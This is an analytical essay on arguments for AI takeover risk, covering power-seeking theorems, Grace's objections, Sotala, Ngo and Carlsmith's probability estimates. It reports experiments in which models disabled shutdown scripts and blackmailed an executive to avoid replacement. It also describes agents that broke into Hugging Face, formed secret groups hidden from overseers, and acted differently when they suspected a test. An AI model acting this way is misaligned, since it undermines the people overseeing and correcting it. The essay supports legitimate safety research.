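This is a theorem, and its proof is fairly intuitive. If a reward function favours the smaller set of futures, swapping the rewards between that set and its copy in the larger set gives a reward function that favours the larger set. So the reward functions that favour the smaller set can never outnumber those that favour the larger one.

However, keeping the most options open is not always the best move. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a small example in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second move is optimal with probability 2/3. Power is an average, so a few very large gains can raise it. Similarly, a lottery with one enormous prize might pay more on average than a steady wage but leave most people who chose it worse off.

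Turner and colleagues also acknowledged that their agent sees its whole environment, which real agents do not, and that trained systems are rarely optimal. One early critic argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computation, and so has little to do with intelligence. A later paper by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, answers much of this by dropping the assumption of optimality. It requires only that the decision-making process be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its target can redirect it towards different outcomes. Many processes are retargetable, including some that learn as they act.

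Turner and colleagues also conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They did not prove this, and said they did not yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, leads an agent to disempower others.

### What the count leaves out

The theorem gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, like giving equal weight to every arrangement of aeroplane windows, so Garfinkel's objection applies to it as well as to the informal argument. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some reward functions are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify good ones, but thought it might still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

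Thorstad illustrates this point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbery at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, but this doesn't make it likely that he could have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange his values so that he prefers a crime, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous.

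He also shows that the count depends on how one describes the world. Suppose the robot's designers replace the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a thousand connected states that the robot can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. Only two states now lie outside Dreamland, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction holds for real AI, designers have an easy way to make it safe. If an intelligent agent would see that a thousand ways of counting sheep are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do. This is a serious problem for using the theorem to forecast how real machines will behave, though it does not refute the theorem itself.

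His main complaint is about how much the argument has to prove. Money would help Thorstad to achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He separates three claims:

- certain means would help an agent to reach most goals;
- many agents will actually pursue those means;
- many agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

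Only the third claim supports a forecast of catastrophe, and he finds that writers have mostly argued for the first. He is right that people often conflate these claims. But his comparison with the bank assumes that the AI has competing values as strong as his own, and the two sides dispute, among other things, whether training would produce such values.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a related conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to *The Veto Variable*, he found that randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards certain choices, including those that keep its options open, but don't guarantee that it will make them. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argued that disempowering humans might close options off by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with.

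Bales and colleagues reply that Gallow's negative results, like the arguments he criticises, depend on drawing desires at random from all possible desires. If training does something else, the results do not settle how real systems will behave. *The Veto Variable* tries to avoid this problem by leaving out any distribution over goals. It treats the human power to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, as long as the AI has to persist to pursue it. This argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, which Grace had asked for, and the paper concedes that it amounts to "an incentive, not a prediction".

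*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the idea of convergence, but accepts that it is often a poor guide to behaviour. In many situations, none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others, so knowing that power is useful does not help to predict its choice. The paper argues that the idea becomes more useful when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This agrees with the parcel calculation, in which a large enough prize makes even a small chance of success worth taking. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether an AI would ever have such a chance.

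### Tests of self-preservation

Since 2025 researchers have tested language models for these incentives by giving them ordinary tasks that conflict with being switched off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) had models solve simple problems on a computer and warned them partway through that it was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown program so that they could finish. In one early test, OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. In later versions the rate reached 97 per cent for some models and instructions, and it varied greatly with the wording.

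Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused by conflicting instructions. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini then stopped resisting. This is good evidence that those models had no strong wish to survive. But instrumental convergence does not require such a wish, and a system that resists shutdown only to finish its work also fits the theory. The result shows that a clear instruction was enough to outweigh the incentive to resist in these models.

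Anthropic ran a harsher test in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one version, the model's goal was to promote American industry. It then read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different aims, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

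Critics called the scenario contrived, and the researchers largely agreed. They had deliberately closed off the harmless ways of reaching the goal and put the means of blackmail in front of the model. They also said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. We can therefore infer little from the percentages about how often a model working in a real company would blackmail anyone. But the results do show that a harmless goal, combined with a threat to it, can be enough to produce serious misconduct in models from several developers.

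The artificial setting may not have exaggerated the problem. When Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it concluded the scenario was a test. If models behave better when they suspect a test, an obviously artificial scenario could make them look safer than they are.

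The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to dismiss as contrived because, although it began in a test, nobody had written the break-in into the scenario and the company's systems were real. The agents took access nobody had given them because it seemed useful for a limited task, as with the delivery AI and its rival's computers.

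## Would advanced AI outmatch humanity as a whole?

The third step of the basic case holds that superhuman AI would have the power to take control, either almost at once or after years of gathering resources. Grace had more objections to this step than to the other two. She had in mind machines only somewhat better than the best humans, and one that tried to take over would face a whole civilisation.

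### Power that comes from other people

Introductions to AI risk often say that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent still would dominate humans. Grace thought this was wrong about where human power comes from. She compared Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average 21st-century American. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly other people's. Earlier generations made discoveries and passed them on to him. He can also coordinate with strangers through banks and instant messages, while Alice could perhaps manage an occasional meeting of several tribes at most.

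A machine with human-level intelligence and nothing else should therefore do about as well as Alice. To do better, it needs society's knowledge. It can read the internet, but people also learn by copying customs and by using things that others made. A factory lets its owner benefit from the thinking of the engineers who built it, even if nobody wrote that thinking down.

Extra intelligence also achieves less than people imagine, because new technology usually takes many people to develop. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with a mathematician as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it. If it took three years, that is 300,000 person-years of work. A machine that could do the work of a thousand people would need 300 years to do it alone. A thousand such machines would need less than four months, provided they could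 divide up the work.

Grace allowed for exceptions in fields that depend on a few outstanding people. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve a 10. Adding more mathematicians of the same ability won't help, so the first machine to solve a 10 surpasses all of humanity even if it is only slightly better than the best individual.

She also doubted that the objection would make much difference. Her best guess was that AI systems would easily beat people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, which could make them even more powerful than the simple story about intelligence implies. The objection, though strong against one somewhat superhuman machine, is therefore much weaker against a million of them.

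An AI's power would also depend heavily on what people allow it to do. A person's power varies enormously with their job, their legal rights and whether anyone listens to them, and people may deny AI systems all of these. Grace expected owners to sell their AI systems' work, just as a household sells its labour instead of developing its own private technology. If the owners keep the money, a system gains only the influence it can slip into its work, for instance by writing an advertisement that sells the product and also slightly serves the system's own ends.

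### People with tools

AI would be competing with people who have AI tools. Grace gave the example of an AI agent that makes pictures, which would be much faster than an artist of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who had an image generator.

Grace thought an agent might still have three advantages over a person using tools. It may be impossible to build an equally capable tool without producing an agent. An agent can also fit every part of a job to the final goal, whereas a tool working on one part lacks information about that goal. And people use their own minds more smoothly than they use a separate device. Someone quick at mental arithmetic will probably find cheaper groceries, but has little advantage in choosing a mortgage, because anyone will use a calculator for that. Grace therefore expected agents to do best at quick, frequent tasks and to have a smaller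 lead in large, slow ones such as advanced science. She argued that a smaller gap would slow the loss of human control and make it easier to counter, for example by subsidising human work, though she did not claim that people would stay ahead.

A reader of her post replied that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs working together will beat a person working with an AI, and the person becomes a "third wheel". That is true only if the person contributes nothing the second AI lacks.

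### Trust, headroom and other advantages

Employers also have to trust the systems they use. Suppose an AI does work worth £100 a day, but its employer thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each day that it will cause £50,000 of damage. The expected damage is £50 a day, so the AI is worth only £50 a day, and the employer hires a reliable person whose work is worth £70 instead. The employer would make the same choice if the AI were perfectly safe but nobody could verify it. Grace presented distrust as one more factor against AI, which a big enough lead in performance would outweigh. If the AI's work were worth £200 a day, the employer would choose the AI.

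Some tasks leave little room to improve on people, which Grace called a lack of headroom. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. Forks are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be, and the weather is so chaotic that AI may not forecast it much further ahead than people do. In a contest, both sides may improve without changing the result, as when brilliant virtual prosecutors face brilliant virtual defence lawyers. There is more headroom where thinking speed limits performance, or where people use clumsy methods, as in mental arithmetic. She guessed that there was a lot of headroom overall, so she did not put much weight on this objection.

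Jenner and Treutlein answered that the argument needs only some tasks to leave room for improvement over human performance, and that taking over the world is one of them. They are right that one dangerous ability would still matter even if many other things, such as forks, are already nearly perfect. But they did not argue for their claim about takeover, because they expected most of their readers to agree with it.

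Grace also questioned whether intelligence wins out over money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty. She noted that elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them, that people with an IQ of 130 earn only roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force. She argued that the range of human ability is often wide, in response to the possible objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much. Chess programs, for example, reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not play at world-champion level until 1997.

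The evidence about people is weaker than it looks, because a clever person can't copy herself or work at the speed of a computer. But it does show that the basic case assumes, without a supporting argument, that a more intelligent party will overtake a less intelligent one that starts with far more of everything else. The case needs this assumption because, although the powerful may tend to become more powerful, an AI would start with no property, votes or allies.

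### How much AI labour, and for whom?

The last of these objections is about how much ability AI systems would have in total. Grace thought that systems with a combined ability slightly above von Neumann's probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. The basic case leaves open where between these extremes the first superhuman systems would fall.

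On Hear This Idea, she said she had come to think of the problem in terms of how much thinking goes towards each goal. A misaligned AI that has to do useful work so that people keep running it can spend only part of its effort on its own plans, and people can use other AI systems to watch it. Suppose AI systems do a tenth as much thinking as humanity and devote 2 per cent of it to their own ends. That equals 0.2 per cent of humanity's thinking, which is probably too little to seize much. If AI thinking grows to a hundred times the human total and the share stays at 2 per cent, the systems put twice as much thought into their own ends as humanity puts into everything. People would then need much of the other 98 per cent to work reliably on their side.

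How quickly the total could grow is uncertain. Some forecasts assume that the computers used to train the first human-level system could then run enormous numbers of copies of it. A contributor to *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, an online discussion of one such forecast, doubted that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that these workers would be useful outside certain sectors. The contributor still found an AI takeover plausible and did not think it required so many copies.

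In *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026), Grace described AI as the industrialisation of thinking, which until recently came almost entirely from human brains. She argued that a flood of new thinking would be very good by itself, and that a more unequal distribution of thinking would be bad but not fatal. She worried about both happening just as AI systems with bad values arrive, because those systems would then probably control most of the new thinking. This claim is more precise than the original third step, since people can try to measure how much thinking is done by machines and whose purposes it serves.

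### Why corporations have not taken over

Grace objected that the basic case would also predict disaster from corporations. Her objection is hardest to answer on this step, because a large firm already outperforms any individual. On Hear This Idea she pointed out that a firm can give each task to the employee who is best at it. She considered the reply that corporations are destroying humanity, but very slowly. In that case, AI might speed them up by letting them put far more thought into finding loopholes.

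Jenner and Treutlein replied that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, since each contains only a small fraction of the world's people. A firm could become a threat if its members were extremely well coordinated, but employees only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate. An AI developer, by contrast, can add computers and run more copies of its system, and the copies may work together far better than employees do.

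This is a good reply, and it supplies the missing premise Grace asked for. It also makes the case depend on AI systems coordinating much better than people. If a million AI agents are as quarrelsome and hard to manage as a million employees, the comparison with corporations becomes reassuring again.

### Catastrophe without complete control

An AI might do terrible damage without being able to defeat everyone. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Kaj Sotala argued that the usual focus on superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage leads people to overlook this possibility.

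He proposed looking instead at "crucial capabilities", the abilities that would let an AI do great harm. His main examples were biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. An AI that was superhuman at one of these and mediocre at everything else would not count as superintelligent, but it could still be a serious danger. How good it would have to be depends on the defences it faces. A pathogen that would devastate a country without vaccines might do little harm in one that can make them within days.

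Sotala also defined a "major strategic advantage" as enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning a risk that could do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An AI that destroyed civilisation and itself in the same attack would have a major advantage but not a decisive one, because it would not end up in control.

A lower threshold also affects when an AI might act. In Bostrom's story, the AI waits until it is sure to win. Sotala pointed out that an AI with rivals may lose its chance if it waits. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of success today and would have a 60 per cent chance in a year, but a rival has a 95 per cent chance of acting first. Waiting gives it only a 3 per cent chance overall, so it should act now, although it will almost certainly fail. In one of his scenarios, many desperate AIs reason this way and do catastrophic damage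 before people contain them. Such disasters could also weaken the institutions needed to control the next system.

He answered the point that people may not give AI much power. An AI does not have to escape if its owners release it for profit, on principle, or because they are dying and have nothing to lose. It might also officially remain an adviser but make the decisions in practice. If its advice to a company had never been wrong, few employees would risk their jobs by going against it.

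Sotala called his argument disjunctive because any one of several routes would be enough for disaster. Three independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give about a 14 per cent chance that at least one leads to disaster. Nearly all the real routes require a capable AI with bad aims, so they are not independent and the total chance is harder to estimate. Ten million deaths would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. His argument makes serious harm from AI more likely than the basic case suggests, but it doesn't show that humanity would permanently lose control.

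### A threshold that moves

Jenner and Treutlein did not answer the objections in this part of Grace's list one by one. They thought it was a mistake to focus on what a somewhat superhuman AI could do, because people would keep building more capable systems. In their view, the important questions were whether some later system would be able to overpower humanity and whether people could make the world safe before it arrived. They thought taking over the world would be easier than making sure that no AI could ever do so.

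The reply works if humanity's ability to defend itself stays roughly the same. But a commenter on their post had objected that this ability also improves, partly with help from AI. Suppose the most capable AI has a power of 1, overpowering humanity takes 100, and AI power doubles every year. If the threshold stays at 100, AI crosses it in less than seven years. If it rises by 50 per cent a year, AI takes about sixteen years, and if it also doubles every year, AI never crosses it. Continued progress in AI therefore does not by itself show that AI will eventually win.

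The reply had another weakness. A reader pointed out that humanity doesn't need to reach permanent safety if the danger falls quickly enough. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent this year and halves every year, the total risk can never exceed 2 per cent. One of the post's two authors agreed that this was a weakness.

The commenter thought the main question was whether AI systems would collude. In the example above, a hundred systems with a power of 1 each would reach the threshold on the first day if they joined forces and their power added up. History supports both sides. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with only 168 soldiers, but military coups need many plotters and often fail because people planning to break their promises have little reason to trust one another. The commenter concluded that making AI more cooperative could be good or bad, since a system that works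 well with people may also work well with other AIs.

One of the two authors admitted that their post had not dealt with this point well. This author thought collusion would become fairly likely at some stage but was not sure the argument depended on it, since even without collusion, progress could be too fast for society to adapt, or people could gradually lose control in the way Christiano described.

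Others in these debates have given reasons to expect AI systems to collude. The systems have a lot in common, especially if they are copies, and might be able to check each other's intentions by reading each other's code. Sceptics ask why AIs would side with each other instead of with some group of people. A single system that sided with people could expose the rest, and people could reward it. The usual reply is that people are unlikely to make a believable offer of a large share of all future resources, which an ambitious AI might hope to win by force. Sceptics also expect the ability to coordinate to grow gradually, so that people would notice the harm while they could still act. One person suggested training AIs to betray each other, but doubted that developers would do so by default, since a developer who puts many agents on one job wants them to cooperate.

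The events of 2026 strengthen the case for worrying about collusion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes three successive secret groups of agents that formed at OpenAI over three months, while people there were largely unaware of them. Roughly 500 agents stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face, yet OpenAI took about a week to work out that its agents were responsible, so the ones that stayed out were not effective informers. But all of these agents belonged to one company, so they are weaker evidence about whether systems from rival developers would work together.

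### People, machines and both together in 2026

Mathematics fits Grace's exception for fields that depend on a few exceptional people. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of a test of research mathematics, where the best score had been about 5 per cent in July 2025. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Distrust matters less in this field because a computer can check a formal proof, and many of the manuscripts include one. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

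AI systems also have a clear lead in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, some of whom could choose their topics, prepare in advance and win £1,000. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the humans, and more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Their advantage came mainly from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

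These results count against Grace's suggestion that there may be little room to improve on humans at influencing people. They support her prediction that AI systems would be very persuasive speakers and that people might willingly give them power. However, the experiments tested only text conversations, and persuading a stranger to donate is much easier than persuading a government to give up control.

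The evidence on people with tools is less encouraging than she hoped. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) combines 1,955 comparisons between people working with AI and people working alone. People with AI did better by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, which would put a typical person with AI ahead of about 70 per cent of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results varied widely between tasks.

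The same pattern appears in medicine. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses 8,723 judgements by clinicians in six settings. In all six, clinicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. For melanoma, clinicians using AI fell short of the AI alone by about a quarter of what they had gained from using it, and by nearly half when the AI also gave explanations. In a coding test in the same work, however, people and the agent together solved 31.11 per cent of the problems, while people alone solved 18.89 per cent and the agent alone solved 0.67 per cent. People therefore seem to add most where the AI is still weak, and that advantage may disappear as the AI improves.

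People could get more out of AI tools than they do. According to the mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a person who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI alone, and would do better if they had information the AI lacked. In practice, people gave the AI's evidence only a little over a quarter of the weight it should have had.

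Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a mole is malignant. The AI's evidence favours cancer by 9 to 1, and her own independent evidence is 3 to 1 against. Multiplying the two gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour, or a 75 per cent chance of cancer. If she gives the AI's evidence a quarter of its proper weight, its odds shrink to the fourth root of 9, or about 1.7 to 1. She then puts the chance of cancer at about 37 per cent and may send the patient home.

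Grace's objections about tools and trust partly conflict. If people distrust AI, employers will be slower to hand work over to it, but people will also make poorer use of the tools that are supposed to help them keep up.

People still contribute much to AI research. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Anthropic says Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. However, people supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. For now this is close to Grace's picture of people doing advanced science with AI, though AI's share of the work is growing quickly.

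Agents are also spreading through the economy. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40 per cent of firms with revenues above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. These figures don't measure what share of all thinking the agents do, which is what matters most in her account.

She was right about who would get the money. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion a year. That money goes to the company, not to Claude. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without owning anything, so keeping the proceeds in human hands limits only one way for AI to gain power. It also does not protect people whose work employers no longer need. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Grace argued that mass unemployment and extinction are basically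 one issue and would happen together in likely scenarios.

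## What did the case look like when restated from first principles?

Between the first wave of criticism and Grace's list of gaps, two researchers rebuilt the case for AI risk from the start. Ngo finished *AGI safety from first principles* in September 2020, and Carlsmith completed *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021. Carlsmith tried to take account of objections by Shah, Drexler and Garfinkel, among others, and thought Ngo's analysis was probably closest to his own. Both men listed their premises and said how sure they were of them, so readers can see how much of the older argument they kept.

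### The second species argument

Ngo's version starts from a comparison with other animals. Intelligence helped humans to gain control over the future of gorillas and chimpanzees, so machines much more intelligent than people might become a second species with similar control over humans. Ngo called this the second species argument and divided it into four claims:

1. People will build AIs that are much better than humans at using general mental skills to understand the world.
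2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals.
3. By default, their goals will be misaligned with what people want.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

He was most confident in claim 1, then 4, 3 and 2, assuming in each case that the earlier claims were true. He worried that his arguments about AI goals relied too much on treating machines like people. But he saw no clear way to avoid the comparison, because humans owe their success to a drive to survive and thrive as well as to their intelligence.

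Carlsmith used the same comparison but saw gaps in it. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the future of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to build and train AI. He still thought that creating agents much more intelligent than humans called for extreme caution. The comparison shows that intelligence can bring control, so the case depends mostly on claims about what goals the machines would have and how people would respond.

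### Goals that come from training

In the paperclip story, a factory owner types in a goal. Ngo objected that this skips over what it means to give an AI a goal. Suppose trainers reward an AI each time it solves a maths problem, and during training it can solve them only by thinking. That training fits the goal of solving maths problems by any means just as well as the narrower goal of solving them by thinking. Outside training, an AI with the broader goal might seize computers to solve more problems, while one with the narrower goal would not. The trainers have written no faulty instruction, but they can't tell from the AI's record in training which goal it has learned.

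Ngo was unsure which kind of goal would be more common. A person who wants a coffee could order ten to make sure at least one arrives. Hardly anyone does this, even when they can easily afford it, because they think of their goal as getting a coffee, not as maximising the probability of getting one. An AI that manages a factory might likewise keep its goal within ordinary limits.

Some kinds of training could make an AI more ambitious. An AI trained against rivals, for example, might keep trying to outcompete them when the stakes were much larger. A reader added that nobody trained humans to launch rockets, so a strategy can appear later even if it was impossible during training. That is a good reason not to rely on the limits of the training environment, but it doesn't show which goal an AI would learn.

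Ngo thought an AI might do advanced intellectual work without goals of its own. In support, he cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Computers could multiply enormous numbers long before robots could walk across a room. Scientific research might likewise be easier to automate than wanting things, which is a much older feature of human minds. The human visual system does very useful thinking without pursuing much of a goal.

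He expected misaligned goals because he thought human desires were complex and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals were inadequate. This premise is weaker than value fragility because it doesn't imply that every small error would make the future worthless. The danger depends on whether the error leads the AI to seek influence. Ngo pointed out that even a highly capable agent might never do so if its goal was to remain subordinate to humans.

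Ngo returned to the argument in 2022 with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They tied it to how companies were already training large neural networks, first on huge amounts of data and then with rewards based on human judgements. They argued that a system trained this way could learn to deceive the people judging it to earn more reward, develop goals that carry over to situations unlike its training, and seek power to achieve those goals. This made the argument easier to test, since researchers could look for early signs of each behaviour in existing models.

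### How people could lose control

The first three claims do not establish the fourth. Ngo wrote that a modern person sent back to the Stone Age would know far more than anyone else alive but probably could not take over the world, because they could be in only one place at a time and would have no quick way to send messages. Software has neither limit. Running an AI takes much less computing power than training it, so a developer that can train one can run many copies. A misaligned system with internet access could also buy or hack machines to copy itself onto.

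Ngo found two types of disaster story most convincing: Christiano's, in which humans gradually lose control to many AIs, and Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, in which a single AI seizes control through technological breakthroughs. Only the second requires one system to get far ahead of the rest, so a sudden jump became one route to disaster rather than a premise of the whole argument.

Ngo still thought the speed of progress mattered, because it affects how well people can react. He asked whether a given rise in an AI's intelligence would produce a larger or smaller rise in the best successor it could build. If the first rise is 10 points and each later one is 20 per cent larger than the one before, the next two are 12 and 14.4 points, and progress keeps accelerating. If each is 20 per cent smaller, the next two are 8 and 6.4 points, and the total rise never exceeds 50 points. Ngo expected AI progress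 to become much faster eventually, but he was much less sure when, and the speed-up might come only after AIs were already far more intelligent than people.

People would also be more likely to keep control if they could see what an AI was planning. Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, AI researchers can read every connection in a neural network and change any of them to see what happens. They can also compare an AI with its earlier versions. If systems slightly less intelligent than humans keep trying to deceive their supervisors, more intelligent ones probably will too. But Ngo saw that this warning might never come, because an AI might realise that it could turn on people and, at the same moment, that the attempt would not work yet. It would then behave as before until it expected to succeed. This is a serious problem for Garfinkel's hope that clumsy deception would come first.

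Developers could reduce the danger by running AIs on secure machines and allowing them only approved actions. Ngo expected competition to make this unlikely, and thought it more plausible that almost everyone would have an AI assistant on their phone. He didn't expect much help from political coordination either, given how poorly governments had handled global warming. A reader was more pessimistic, arguing that people would use AIs in their conflicts with one another and remove safeguards to win.

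Ngo's account describes what control depends on but doesn't show that people would lose it. He also suggested that people might need to stay in charge only until AIs were much better than humans at safety research, provided that those AIs were aligned and people used the AIs' research to build the next ones. This is a lower bar for success than permanent control over arbitrarily intelligent machines.

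Ngo separated whether the argument was right from how seriously to take it. In an analogy from Stuart Russell, humanity receives a message that aliens will land within a century. Preparing would make sense even if people doubted the message or thought the aliens might be friendly. But Ngo warned against using this reasoning to justify work on a risk far below 1 per cent. If the risk were that low, he thought, the field's basic concepts were probably confused, and researchers would need to fix them before they could make AI safer.

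### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith was more specific about which systems worried him. They have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
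- Strategic awareness: those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

He called these APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". An AI could have all three properties if it ran a company, planned years ahead and understood that controlling the board would make it harder to replace. A program that designed better engines than any engineer would lack strategic awareness if it didn't understand that someone might switch it off.

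*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
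| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

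The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent.

Carlsmith's 80 per cent for premise 2 was the probability of strong incentives to build systems with all three properties, not the chance that anyone would try to build an AI agent. He kept 20 per cent for the possibility that people would get most of what they wanted from other kinds of AI, including collections of specialised systems like Drexler's. He also used "incentives" in an unusual way. If people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fireproof ones.

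Premise 3 concerns only the situations a system would actually meet. An AI that would seize power if someone gave it an army counts as safe for Carlsmith's purposes if nobody ever gives it one. He expected it to be very difficult to build an AI that would never seek power in any situation, but was much less sure how difficult it would be to build one that doesn't seek power in the situations it meets. An AI might pretend to be safe, but it would have to care about being released and avoid detection by people looking for deception. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many faults, and fifty years is a long time to fix them.

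For premise 4, he thought that people would probably see smaller failures first and that companies would have strong reasons to avoid large ones. But he expected less careful developers to take the risk and put pressure on the rest. He put premise 5 at 40 per cent because $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a system that had done that much harm would still need computers, money, factories or human help to disempower everyone. It might also face people with well-aligned AIs of their own.

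Carlsmith admitted that he hadn't thought very much about premise 6. He was unconvinced by the objection that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the right values and act on them. A chess program that aims to lose does not start trying to win as it gets better at chess, or conclude that it should reduce poverty instead.

### What the two men kept

Neither restatement relies on a sudden jump that puts one machine in charge of the world, the assumption that critics had attacked most successfully. Both also avoid building on utility maximisation, though Carlsmith later told a critic that he had probably included similar ideas in his report without noticing.

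| Criticised premise | Ngo | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden jump | Dropped as a requirement; speed affects whether people keep control | Dropped as a requirement; speed affects whether people can correct failures |
| One unified agent | Weakened: a group of AIs can act as an agent | Weakened: many systems can do the damage together |
| Utility maximisation | Replaced by six traits of an agent | Replaced by planning and strategic awareness |
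| Value fragility | Weakened to misaligned goals by default | Mostly replaced by unintended power-seeking |
| Instrumental convergence | Kept for agents with large-scale goals | Kept for agents that plan and understand power |
| AI can overpower humanity | Kept, depending on speed, transparency, deployment and coordination | Kept, at 40% once major damage has occurred |

Carlsmith's restatement improves the case most in its treatment of values. Grace later asked how much error in an AI's values people could tolerate, and Carlsmith's answer is in effect any error that doesn't lead the AI to seek power. Value fragility comes up again only in premise 6, which concerns how good a future under the AI's control would be.

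Instrumental convergence changed much less in the restatement. Carlsmith argued that an agent that plans and understands power will by default have reasons to gain it, but he did not work out when those reasons would outweigh the risk of failure. He later accepted that his report had somewhat neglected such trade-offs. The delivery company from the earlier calculation could satisfy all three parts of his definition and still have good reason to leave humans in charge.

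### How far the 5 per cent moves

Halving the probability of any one premise halves the result. How much the result can rise depends on the premise, because some were already close to certain. Raising premise 6 to 100% adds less than a third of a percentage point, while premises 3 and 5 have the most room to rise.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Premise 1 is certain | 7.9% |
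| Premise 3 falls from 40% to 20% | 2.6% |
| Premise 3 is certain | 12.8% |
| Premises 3 and 5 both rise to 80% | 20.6% |
| Every premise is 90% | 53% |

In the top row, Carlsmith gives a 35 per cent chance that nobody will be able to build such systems affordably by 2070. This doubt is unrelated to whether the systems would be safe. A reader who is now sure that building them will be possible by then, and who accepts his other figures, would therefore start from an estimate of about 8 per cent.

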